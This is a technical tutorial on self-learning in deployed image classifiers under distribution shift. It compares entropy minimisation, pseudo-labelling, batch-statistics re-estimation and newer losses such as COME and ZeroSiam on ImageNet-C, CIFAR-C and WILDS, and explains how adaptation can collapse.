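# Self-learning in deployed vision models under distribution shift: when entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling help and when they harm

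## What it means for a deployed model to learn from its own predictions

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled pictures by adjusting numbers called parameters, which normally stay fixed after deployment. In self-learning, the deployed model keeps adjusting some of its parameters on the images it has to classify. It does this without labels or the original training data, so it learns only from its own predictions. The two main forms are entropy minimisation, which makes the model's predictions more confident, and pseudo-labelling, which trains the model on its predictions as if they were correct. Both are types of test-time adaptation, a wider group of methods that update a model on the unlabelled images it receives in use.

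### Distribution shift

Self-learning is a response to distribution shift, in which the images in use differ from the training images, for example because of fog, and accuracy usually falls. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added artificial fog to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes. They also applied fourteen other kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow, and the damaged copies are known as ImageNet-C. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classifies about 76% of the clean photographs correctly. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured its accuracy on ImageNet-C at 39.2%.

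*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital system that has to work with a different scanner from the one used for its training images. The developers may not know in advance which scanner it will be, and they may not be allowed to pool images from many hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that a tumour classifier for tissue slides was right on 93.2% of image patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but on 70.3% from a new hospital. Citing earlier work on similar slides, the paper identifies differences in staining as the likely main cause, so the scanner is only part of what changes between hospitals.

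Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes. It misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions of the same classes.

In all three examples, the distribution of images, p(x), changes between training and use, but the distribution of labels for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs. Real deployments mix the two. Koh and colleagues note that images from wildlife cameras at different sites differ in lighting, angle and vegetation, and also in which animals appear.

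### Predictions as a training signal

For each image the network computes one score f(j) per class j and converts the scores into class probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

p(j) = exp f(j) / Σₖ exp f(k)

Say a picture gets 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for wolf and 0.1 for fox. Entropy measures how spread out such a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j)

With natural logarithms, the dog picture has an entropy of 0.80. An even split over the three classes would give the maximum, 1.10, and complete certainty would give 0. Entropy minimisation changes the model's parameters to lower the entropy, for instance to 0.39 if the probabilities become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

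A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were the true label:

pseudo-label = the class j with the largest p(j)

Pseudo-labelling uses the model's most probable class as the training label. If that class is "dog", training on it raises the probability of dog, as entropy minimisation also does. (Some variants keep the full set of probabilities as a soft label.) If the animal is a wolf, both methods raise the probability of the wrong class, and nothing in either formula can reveal the error.

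Self-learning therefore relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Tent*, the paper that introduced the entropy-minimising method of that name, using corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that entropy rose with heavier corruption. Entropy on a single image can be lowered trivially by giving all the probability to the class that already leads, which never changes the prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise entropy over a batch, adjusting parameters that all the images share, so that a change made for one image also affects the predictions for the others. This sharing also makes collapse possible, where the model predicts one or a few classes whatever the image.

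### Normalisation layers and batch-statistics re-estimation

The parameters that Tent changes sit in the network's normalisation layers. Inside a network an image becomes a set of internal signals, or channels, and a normalisation layer rescales each channel to a standard range. In batch normalisation the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a spread σ (the standard deviation), and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β, the affine parameters:

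output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

During training, the layer computes μ and σ from each batch. After training, standard practice is to freeze both at values from the training data, as *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) describes. Group and layer normalisation instead compute the statistics from one image at a time, so they have no stored values to freeze.

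Frozen normalisation statistics no longer match the data under shift. Suppose a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog changes these to 2 and 0.5. A value of 2.5 is then only one standard deviation above the mean. The frozen statistics normalise it to (2.5 − 0) / 1 = 2.5, which would have been extreme in training, and the result feeds into every later layer. Statistics computed from the foggy images normalise it to (2.5 − 2) / 0.5 = 1.

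Batch-statistics re-estimation makes this correction throughout the network. The operator passes a batch of new images through the model, and each batch normalisation layer computes μ and σ for each channel from that batch instead of using the stored values. All learned parameters, including γ and β, stay the same. The method uses no loss or training step, and Nado and colleagues describe it as a one-line code change.

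A small batch gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues blend old and new:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(old) + n/(N + n) · μ(new), and likewise for the variance σ²

Here n is the number of new images, and N is the number of images the old statistics count for. With N and n both at 16, the fog example gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.625. The value 2.5 then normalises to about 1.9, which lies between the results from the old and new statistics alone. They suggest an N between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 new images are available.

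Adapting the statistics raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% with the full set of images for each corruption. When the old statistics were given no weight, adaptation needed around eight images to beat the unadapted model, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. The procedure assumes that the images in a batch share the same shift, as they do when they all come from one camera in the same fog.

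Tent uses the same recomputed statistics but also updates γ and β after each batch to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. These affine parameters make up less than 1% of the model, and all other weights stay fixed.

### When the updates happen

The same loss can run on three different schedules, and results from one do not carry over to another.

In online adaptation, the model predicts on each batch and updates before moving to the next. Tent by default predicts before it updates, so each batch benefits only from updates on earlier batches. This schedule suits a live camera feed, where there is no time to process a batch twice.

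If the images have already been collected, the model can instead update over one or more passes through the whole set before giving its final predictions. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues report 44.0% error when the model predicted online and 42.3% when it updated first and predicted afterwards. When they adapted a model from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, the error was 10.0% with one pass and 8.2% with ten.

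Adaptation can also restart for each image. The model adapts to one image, predicts, and then returns to the weights it had before any adaptation, so neither mistakes nor useful changes carry over to the next image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that MEMO, a 2021 method of this kind, minimises the entropy of the average prediction over several altered copies of the image. Rusak and colleagues consider it unsurprising that methods with many images to learn from do better than MEMO, and decline to compare their own with it on those terms.

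### The standard test sets

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra corruption per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Rusak and colleagues use these four hold-out corruptions to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keep the other 15 for the final test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), however, describes ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions, and Nado and colleagues also tested on 19. Testing on all 19 is harmless as long as the extra four were not used for tuning. Some papers report only severity 5, the hardest, so an error rate on ImageNet-C is hard to interpret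 without knowing which severities it covers.

The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c it adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network whose error rates A serve as the yardstick:

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)]

The mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better; AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a worse network can score more. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it also means that the mCE is not the percentage of images misclassified. The best model of Rusak and colleagues, a very large network after adaptation, had an mCE of 22.0% and an ordinary error of 17.1%. For the unadapted ResNet-50, the figures were 76.7% and 60.8%. In both cases the ordinary error is a little under four fifths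 of the mCE, but this ratio is only a rough guide because it depends on which corruptions the mistakes fall on. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) helpfully reports the plain average error alongside the mCE, and warns that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for the benchmark.

CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C apply the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images in each of two small-image datasets, one with 10 classes and the other with 100. Running them takes little compute, and many methods were first tested on them.

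The other ImageNet variants contain no artificial damage. ImageNet-R, used in the drawings example above, contains 30,000 renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 misclassified them. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 left after removing those the network classified correctly, and picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. ResNet-50's accuracy on it is roughly zero because the images were selected for that network's errors, so the score should not count as a measurement of the network.

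ImageNetV2 comes closest to having no shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedure to get 10,000 new photographs, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. A later re-analysis, cited by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, put the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how the new images were chosen. Schneider and colleagues found no improvement from re-estimating batch statistics on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A. ImageNetV2 is therefore useful for checking what adaptation does when there is little to correct.

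WILDS gathers ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Six consist of images (wildlife cameras, tissue slides, cell microscopy, wheat fields and two kinds of satellite picture), and the others hold text, program code or molecules. The tissue set, Camelyon17, has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Accuracy at the new hospital was 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, so a gain of a few points from a single run proves little. Koh and colleagues built WILDS because robustness to artificial corruption need not carry over to shifts in the field, and anyone deploying a model should give these datasets more weight than ImageNet-C. Researchers still use them, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025)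 tests on three, including Camelyon17.

### The two baselines

Self-learning has to beat two simpler options, leaving the source model unchanged and re-estimating batch statistics. Figures from Wang and colleagues show why comparing it with only one of them is not enough. The figures are error rates in percent for final predictions made after the updates, and the CIFAR rows are for severity 5.

| Test | Source model | Re-estimation only | Tent |
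|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 71.3 | not given | 79.8 |

On CIFAR10-C the error fell by 26.5 points, and re-estimation alone accounts for 23.5 of them. Anyone who compared Tent only with the source model would credit entropy minimisation with almost nine times what it contributed. The bottom row is a case of net harm, where the adapted model ended up worse than the unadapted one.

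Re-estimation sometimes does worse than the unadapted source model. When Schneider and colleagues applied it to a large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, mCE rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Networks without batch normalisation cannot use re-estimation, so the source model is their only baseline. An operator who is free to choose the network should still consider re-estimation. In the same experiments, an unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalisation reached 72.4% mCE. The batch-normalised version was worse unadapted, at 76.7%, but re-estimation lowered its mCE to 62.2%.

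### Where the methods came from

The term self-learning goes back to Tsypkin (1968), who set out criteria for judging it and algorithms to optimise them. Rusak and colleagues quote the definition as learning with "no external indication concerning the correctness of the response". In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, adding the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones as a penalty with an adjustable weight. This helped most when the classes were well separated. On a problem built so that the true boundary ran through the middle of the clusters, cross-validation on the labelled examples pushed the weight close to zero, and the method did no damage. The usual reference for pseudo-labels is Lee (2013). Re-estimating batch statistics for a new domain dates from a 2016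 method called AdaBN. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues, Nado and colleagues, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* all applied the idea to corrupted images. Tent, first posted that year and published in 2021, combined re-estimation with entropy minimisation. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) credits it with the concept of fully test-time adaptation, in which the model adapts using only its own parameters and the incoming images. Tent kept Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy term but dropped the labelled examples, which they had used to find out when the term's weight should be close to zero.

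## Choosing the loss: entropy, pseudo-labels or a robust variant

A loss is the quantity that each update lowers, and self-learning needs one that works without true labels. All the usual candidates fall as predictions become more confident. They differ in how strongly each image affects the model, which their gradients show. The gradient with respect to a class score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. Updates go against the gradient, so a negative value raises the score and a positive value lowers it. (In practice the updates change parameters that all images share, so a score moves only as far as those parameters allow.)

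### Formulas and gradients

Pseudo-labelling uses two copies of the model. The teacher supplies the labels and the student trains on them. Both start from the source model, and the operator can copy the student's weights into the teacher as often as desired. Let p(j) be the student's probability for class j, t(j) the teacher's, and i the class that the teacher ranks first. The four main losses for one image are then:

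- hard pseudo-label: −log p(i)
- soft pseudo-label: −Σⱼ t(j) log p(j)
- entropy: H = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j)
- robust pseudo-labelling (RPL): (1 − p(i)^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

The RPL formula is the generalised cross-entropy that Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) designed for training with some wrong labels. As q approaches 0, it becomes the hard-label loss, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p(i). Rusak and colleagues introduced it to test-time adaptation because a teacher under distribution shift will inevitably make mistakes.

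All four gradients follow from the derivative of the class probabilities with respect to a score f(c):

∂p(j)/∂f(c) = p(j) · ([j = c] − p(c))

The bracket [j = c] equals 1 when j and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. For the hard label, the derivative of −log p(i) is −1/p(i), which cancels the factor p(i) and leaves p(c) − [c = i]. For RPL, the derivative of the loss with respect to p(i) is −p(i)^(q−1), so the result is the hard-label gradient multiplied by p(i)^q. The soft label gives p(c) − t(c). For entropy, the sum simplifies to

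∂H/∂f(c) = p(c) · (−log p(c) − H)

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out this last derivation line by line.

Suppose an image gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. Its entropy is 0.832, and the gradients are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Entropy gradient | −0.283 | 0.141 | 0.142 |
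| Hard-label gradient | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| RPL gradient, q = 0.8 | −0.242 | 0.177 | 0.065 |

The RPL row is the hard-label row multiplied by 0.665^0.8, or about 0.72. All three losses raise the leading class's logit. The hard-label loss lowers the other two classes' logits in proportion to their probabilities, while entropy lowers them almost equally.

Minimising entropy can also raise more than one class, because the gradient with respect to a class's logit is negative whenever its probability is above e^(−H). With probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, the gradients are −0.079, −0.056 and 0.135, so the first two classes rise and the third falls. A hard label for the first class would push the second down with a gradient of 0.44, even though the two are nearly tied.

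The soft-label gradient is zero whenever teacher and student agree, so a student that starts as a copy of its teacher gets no initial update from this loss. Entropy is the soft-label loss with t = p, but its gradient is not zero because the label changes with the scores. The whole entropy gradient comes through the label, so treating the label as a constant (with "detach" in PyTorch) disables entropy minimisation.

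### Which images drive the update

The next table gives the size of the gradient on the leading score for a ten-class model, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine classes. Changing the learning rate would rescale a whole column, so the useful comparison is down each column.

| Top probability | Hard label | RPL, q = 0.8 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0 |
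| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Hard labels give the most influence to the images the model is least sure about, whose labels are also the most likely to be wrong. RPL reduces that influence by multiplying it by p(i)^0.8, where p(i) is the top probability. This factor can be smaller when there are more classes. With ten classes, the top probability is at least 0.1, so the factor is at least 0.16. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the factor can fall to 0.004.

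Under the entropy loss, images with intermediate confidence have the most influence. The gradient vanishes when the probabilities are uniform, because −log p(c) then equals H for every class and the bracket in the formula is zero. It also vanishes when the model is certain, because log p for the leading class and H are both zero, and the bracket for every other class is multiplied by a probability of zero.

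Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, see the fading of the gradient at high confidence as a defect and call it "reward collapse", which is different from the collapse where a model predicts one class for everything. They argue that confident images carry the most reliable signal and should count for more. Training on such an image can do little to improve its own prediction, but the gradient also changes the shared parameters, and so the predictions for other images.

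### Comparisons on ImageNet-C

Rusak and colleagues compared the losses on the four hold-out corruptions of ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. They also tested a confidence threshold, which drops every image whose top probability is below a set value. The figures are mCE in percent:

| Loss | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-label | 60.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Hard pseudo-label | 53.8 | 51.9 | 52.4 |
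| RPL | 49.7 | 49.9 | 51.8 |

The unadapted model scored 69.5, and re-estimating the batch statistics lowered this to 60.2 before any training. Soft labels therefore added almost nothing to re-estimation, which is consistent with their gradient being zero at the start.

A threshold helped hard labels because it removes the uncertain images that otherwise dominate their gradient. RPL already gives those images little weight, so a threshold mainly deprives it of data. At a threshold of 0.9 the two methods perform almost equally, because the RPL factor lies between 0.92 and 1 for probabilities above 0.9, which makes the two losses almost the same. An operator using RPL can therefore omit the threshold and has one fewer setting to choose without labels. The exponent also needs little tuning, since mCE varied only from 49.5 to 49.1 between q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Rusak and colleagues used 0.8 throughout.

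How often the teacher was updated mattered more. RPL reached 54.0 with a teacher that never changed, 49.7 with one updated after each pass over the images, and 49.2 with one updated at every step. More than half of the improvement over re-estimation therefore came from labels that the source model had fixed in advance, and the rest required labels that improved along with the student. Updating at every step also removes the need to store a second model.

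Whether RPL or entropy worked better depended on the data. On the hold-out corruptions, RPL did better, scoring 48.9 against 50.0 with ResNet-50, 42.0 against 43.0 with the larger ResNeXt-101, and 21.3 against 22.2 with EfficientNet-L2, the largest network tested (lower is better). On CIFAR10-C, entropy had the lower error, 8.5% against 9.0%. The pattern mostly held on the other test sets, with gaps of up to about two points. Rusak and colleagues recommend trying both losses on new data, which requires some labelled images.

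The comparison also depends on the number of passes over the data. With ResNet-50, entropy did best after one pass and RPL after five. After one pass, entropy was ahead, at 50.0 against RPL's 51.1. ResNeXt-101 showed the same order after one pass, 43.0 against 43.4, but EfficientNet-L2 did better with RPL even with only one pass. A live camera feed allows one pass, so RPL's one-point lead is a poor reason to prefer it there. A better reason is that RPL tolerates mistakes in the settings: at ten times the best learning rate, ResNet-50 was at 72.5 with entropy and 52.5 with RPL after one pass.

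### The two-point model and temperatures

The losses above use unscaled class scores. Dividing all scores by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities flattens the distribution if τ is above 1 and sharpens it if τ is below 1. Rusak and colleagues gave the student and teacher separate temperatures, τₛ and τₜ, which lets the soft-label formula express all the losses except RPL. Hard labels are the limit as τₜ goes to 0. In entropy minimisation, the gradient also flows through the label.

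To find which temperatures are safe, they analysed a linear classifier with two classes and followed its scores on only two images. Each image has one score y, and the probability of the first class is σ(y/τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y/τ)), where τ is the temperature, so a score of zero makes the two classes equally likely. They wanted to know whether training pulls small scores towards zero, where the model can no longer classify, or pushes them away from it.

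The argument is easiest to follow for one image and a teacher that always equals the student. Pseudo-labelling then changes the score at a rate proportional to

(1/τₛ) · [σ(y/τₜ) − σ(y/τₛ)]

Near zero, σ(y/τ) is about 1/2 + y/(4τ), so the rate becomes

y/(4τₛ) · (1/τₜ − 1/τₛ)

This has the same sign as y when τₛ is greater than τₜ, and small scores then grow. Entropy minimisation adds a second term, y/(4τₛτₜ), for the gradient through the label. The sum is

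y/(4τₛ) · (2/τₜ − 1/τₛ)

and small scores grow when τₛ is greater than τₜ/2. A second image couples the two scores but leaves both conditions unchanged. Rusak and colleagues also proved the pseudo-label condition for a teacher that lags behind the student.

Ordinary entropy minimisation, with both temperatures at 1, meets its condition, and so do hard labels. For soft labels at equal temperatures, the rate is exactly zero. When Rusak and colleagues varied the two temperatures in real adaptation runs on CIFAR10-C, adaptation succeeded and failed roughly where the conditions predict. In simulations of the small model, the area of failure moved with the learning rate and starting weights, but not into the region that is safe under the theory.

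The result can be used to rule out some temperature settings before a search, but it does not protect against the failure operators usually fear, which is confidently predicting one class. "Collapse" in this two-class model means the opposite, even odds on every image. Entropy minimisation at standard temperatures meets the model's conditions, yet in the ResNet-50 runs with too high a learning rate it reached an mCE of 131 after five passes, worse than AlexNet. The conditions do not involve true labels, so they cannot be used to distinguish correct confident predictions from wrong ones. The two-class model also cannot explain why RPL did better on ImageNet and entropy minimisation did better on smaller datasets, the observation that prompted the analysis.

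### Deriving the loss from how the model was trained

Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, first searched for the best loss by training a small neural network to compute it from the class scores. Using labelled images from the four validation corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, they trained this network to minimise the errors of a ResNet-26 adapted with it. On the 15 test corruptions, the learned loss reached 12.35% error, against 13.14% for Tent. Its curve looked like entropy with a temperature and a scale factor, and replacing the network with that formula gave 12.32% error. They got entropy again when they repeated the search with different architectures. They got a different result, close to a negative squared norm of the scores, only when they changed the loss used to train the classifier.

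Their explanation starts from training losses of the form

L = F(f) − y · f

where f is the vector of class scores, y the true label written as a vector, and F a fixed function. For cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, F is the logarithm of Σⱼ exp f(j). A flexible model trained for long enough comes close to the minimum of L on each training image. At that minimum the derivative is zero, so ∇F(f) = y, and the label can be read off from the scores. On unlabelled images, Goyal and colleagues therefore put ∇F(f) in place of y. This is the conjugate pseudo-label, and it gives the adaptation loss

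F(f) − ∇F(f) · f

For cross-entropy, ∇F is the vector of class probabilities and the loss equals the entropy. The scores 2, 1 and 0 give F = 2.408 and ∇F · f = 1.575, which differ by the 0.832 found above. For a model trained with squared error, F is half the squared length of f. The conjugate label is then f itself and the loss is minus half that squared length, which agrees with the search.

The derivation assumes that the source model is still close to a minimum on the shifted images. This assumption is reasonable for light fog but doubtful when the model gets most images wrong, so the argument is weakest when there are the most errors to correct. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not determined which loss is optimal, and they searched only functions of one image's scores at a time.

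The theory predicts that a model trained with a loss other than cross-entropy will adapt better with the conjugate of that loss than with entropy. PolyLoss, for example, adds to cross-entropy a multiple of 1 − p for the true class, and its conjugate label differs from the ordinary probabilities. For PolyLoss models, adapting with the conjugate loss gave an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, against 45.5% for entropy with a tuned temperature. The gap was wider in adapting from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits (10.7% against 14.3%) and on VisDA-C, a shift from synthetic to real images (38.4% against 44.1%). An operator should therefore find out which loss the source model was trained with before defaulting to entropy.

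Their results for ordinary cross-entropy models weaken the case for RPL. All methods had one pass and the same tuning procedure, and the figures are error rates in percent:

| Test | Entropy, T = 1 | Entropy, tuned T | RPL, T = 1 | RPL, tuned T | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 13.07 | 12.51 | 13.97 | 12.85 | 13.95 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.15 | 36.10 | 39.80 | 36.37 | 45.22 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.82 | 45.36 | 45.68 | 45.61 | 45.43 |

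Here T is a single temperature for the whole loss. With T tuned, entropy minimisation was level with RPL or slightly ahead on all three tests. The results in the table differ by less than half a point on ImageNet-C, but on CIFAR-100-C tuning T alone improved entropy minimisation by five points.

Temperature probably helps for the same reason that RPL does, by moving influence from uncertain images to confident ones. In a three-class problem, for example, a confident image might have scores of 6, 0 and 0 and an uncertain one scores of 1, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the entropy gradients on their leading scores are 0.03 and 0.24 in size, so the uncertain image has eight times the influence. At T = 3 they are 0.11 and 0.03, so the confident image has about four times the influence. However, Goyal and colleagues chose T using labelled corrupted images and left it at 1 where they had none. An operator without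 labels can't choose T that way either.

### Losses from 2024 to 2026

Most newer methods modify entropy instead of replacing it. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes entropy minimisation as the base objective of most work on adapting to changing conditions, usually combined with other terms. One alternative is TEA, which lowers an energy computed from the scores and, according to the survey, has more stable gradients under severe shift. However, in a comparison in *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024), TEA averaged 46.9% accuracy on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, against 52.8% for Tent.

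COME itself changes two things about entropy. First, it gives the model an extra option, "don't know". With K classes and S = Σⱼ exp f(j), each class gets a belief of (exp f(j) − 1)/S, and the remaining K/S is uncertainty. The scores 2, 1 and 0 become beliefs of 0.575, 0.155 and 0, with an uncertainty of 0.270. COME then minimises the entropy of these four numbers, which can fall either by favouring a class or by favouring uncertainty. (Taken literally, the formula gives a negative belief, with no logarithm, to any class whose score is below zero, so an implementation has to guard against that.)

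The second change holds the length of the score vector constant while computing the gradient. Multiplying all scores by a number above 1 makes any prediction more confident without changing which class leads, and this constraint prevents the update from raising confidence that way. In the worked example, it changes the gradient of plain entropy from (−0.283, 0.141, 0.142) to (−0.113, 0.226, 0.142). The leading class's score rises less, and more of the change comes from lowering the score of its nearest rival.

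With a ViT-Base, a transformer that uses layer normalisation, COME raised Tent's accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2% on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. It raised the accuracy of SAR, a later entropy method that skips unreliable images, from 54.2% to 64.2%. Almost two thirds of the gain over Tent came from snow and frost, where Tent had fallen below the unadapted model. The average gain on the other 13 corruptions was about 3.5 points, so COME is partly a better loss and partly a safeguard against failure.

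Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The "don't know" option alone gave 52.7% accuracy, no better than Tent, and the length constraint alone gave 60.9%. But adding the option to the constraint raised accuracy on the worst corruption from 25.5% to 51.7%. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's confidence for each image, but the limit is too loose to explain the results. In the three-class example, it allows a probability of 0.99997 for an image that starts at 0.665.

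COME's gains did not carry over to every network. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) added COME to DeYO, another entropy method that selects images, and tested the combination on five architectures. It did well on ViT-Base but left accuracy unchanged from the unadapted model on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. When they mixed all 15 corruptions in one stream, accuracy fell from 31.3% to 19.1% on Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, and from 34.7% to 23.7% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network. The published ViT-Base figures are therefore not a reliable guide to COME's performance on small models.

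Ma and colleagues split the entropy formula into −Σⱼ p(j) f(j), which rewards high scores, and log Σⱼ exp f(j), which penalises them. For the leading class in the worked example, the first part pushes the score up by 0.948 and the second pushes it down by 0.665, leaving the 0.283 found earlier. Their loss, AdaDEM, divides by the size of the reward so that confident images count for more, and replaces the penalty with a class-balancing term. On ImageNet-C it raised Tent's accuracy from 40.0% to 44.8% with ResNet-50 and from 53.1% to 61.5% with ViT-Base. Rescaling the reward alone added 3.7 points on ResNet-50 but only 0.9 on ViT-Base, where most of the gain came from the class-balancing term. Adding AdaDEM to methods that already select images improved accuracy by between 0 points (DeYO) and 11.5 points (SAR). To estimate the most that classical entropy minimisation can achieve, Ma and colleagues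 also tuned a temperature for the first part and a weight for the second, using labels for about 20% of the test images. In the same tests this variant, DEM*, reached 41.8% with ResNet-50 and 56.0% with ViT-Base, both lower than AdaDEM, which uses no labels.

*Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) generalises the entropy formula with an adjustable exponent and uses the new entropy to pick the more reliable of several views of an image.

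Any loss built only on confidence can reach nearly the same value in models with very different accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two DeYO runs on zoom blur that differed only in the random seed. One ended with an entropy of 0.247 and 45.1% accuracy, and the other with a slightly lower entropy of 0.241 but only 34.6% accuracy.

ZeroSiam minimises entropy with an added constraint. It inserts a small linear layer before the classifier, which initially leaves its input unchanged, and minimises the entropy of the prediction made through that layer. A second term penalises any difference between this prediction and the ordinary one, which is treated as a fixed target. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it took the same time as Tent, 193 seconds for 50,000 images. Its average accuracy across the five networks on ordinary shuffled streams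 was 50.1%, against 33.5% for Tent and 29.0% without adaptation.

In tests using ViT-Base on images that arrived in class order, the constraint also improved accuracy with each of four base losses. Accuracy rose from 47.3% to 64.1% with entropy, from 45.8% to 63.3% with a squared-probability loss, from 44.0% to 62.2% with a variant of entropy that keeps its gradient at high confidence, and from 43.2% to 61.6% with cross-entropy. The constraint added about 17 to 18 points in each case, whereas switching between base losses changed accuracy by about four points at most.

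## Why sharper predictions first help and then harm

The images in a test stream have no labels, so self-learning adds no information about which predictions are right. Accuracy still rises in many of the tests above, sometimes by more than ten points. But if the updates go on too long or the shift is severe, training on the same loss can reduce accuracy to almost zero.

### Zero entropy without a correct prediction

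A model that gives "dog" a probability of 1 for every image has zero entropy, and so does a model that classifies every image correctly with complete certainty. With 1,000 equally common classes, the first model is right on 0.1% of images and the second on all of them, yet their entropy loss is the same. Averaging the loss over a batch doesn't distinguish them, because each image's entropy depends only on the prediction for that image.

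Whether adaptation helps therefore depends on how the model's weights change from their starting values. Tent limits these changes by keeping most weights fixed, including those of the final layer. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the final layer converts into class scores. The final layer divides the space of embeddings into one region per class. Because Tent keeps the boundaries between these regions fixed, it can change an image's predicted class only by moving the image's embedding into another region.

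Changing the scales and shifts that Tent updates is enough to make a model collapse. Chen and colleagues tracked Tent on images with severe artificial snow, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. The class scores grew quickly, and the score vectors of different images pointed increasingly in the same direction. Larger scores make every prediction more confident, and a shared direction gives every image the same top class. Both changes lower entropy, whether or not the predictions are right.

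### Adapting only on misclassified images

Tent's original justification was that confident predictions are usually right, so the model should strengthen them. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, split into an adaptation set and a holdout set. They removed every image that the model initially classified correctly from one copy of the adaptation set, and every image whose true class was among the model's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 guesses from other copies. They ran Tent for 1,000 steps on each copy and measured accuracy on the holdout set.

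Accuracy rose by 12.38 points with all images, by 10.50 without the images the model initially classified correctly, and by 7.88 without any image whose true class was in the model's top ten predictions. The initially correct images made up 45% of the set and were more confidently classified, with a mean entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the whole set. The other 55% must therefore have had a mean entropy of about 3.65. Removing images by their initial entropy gave similar results.

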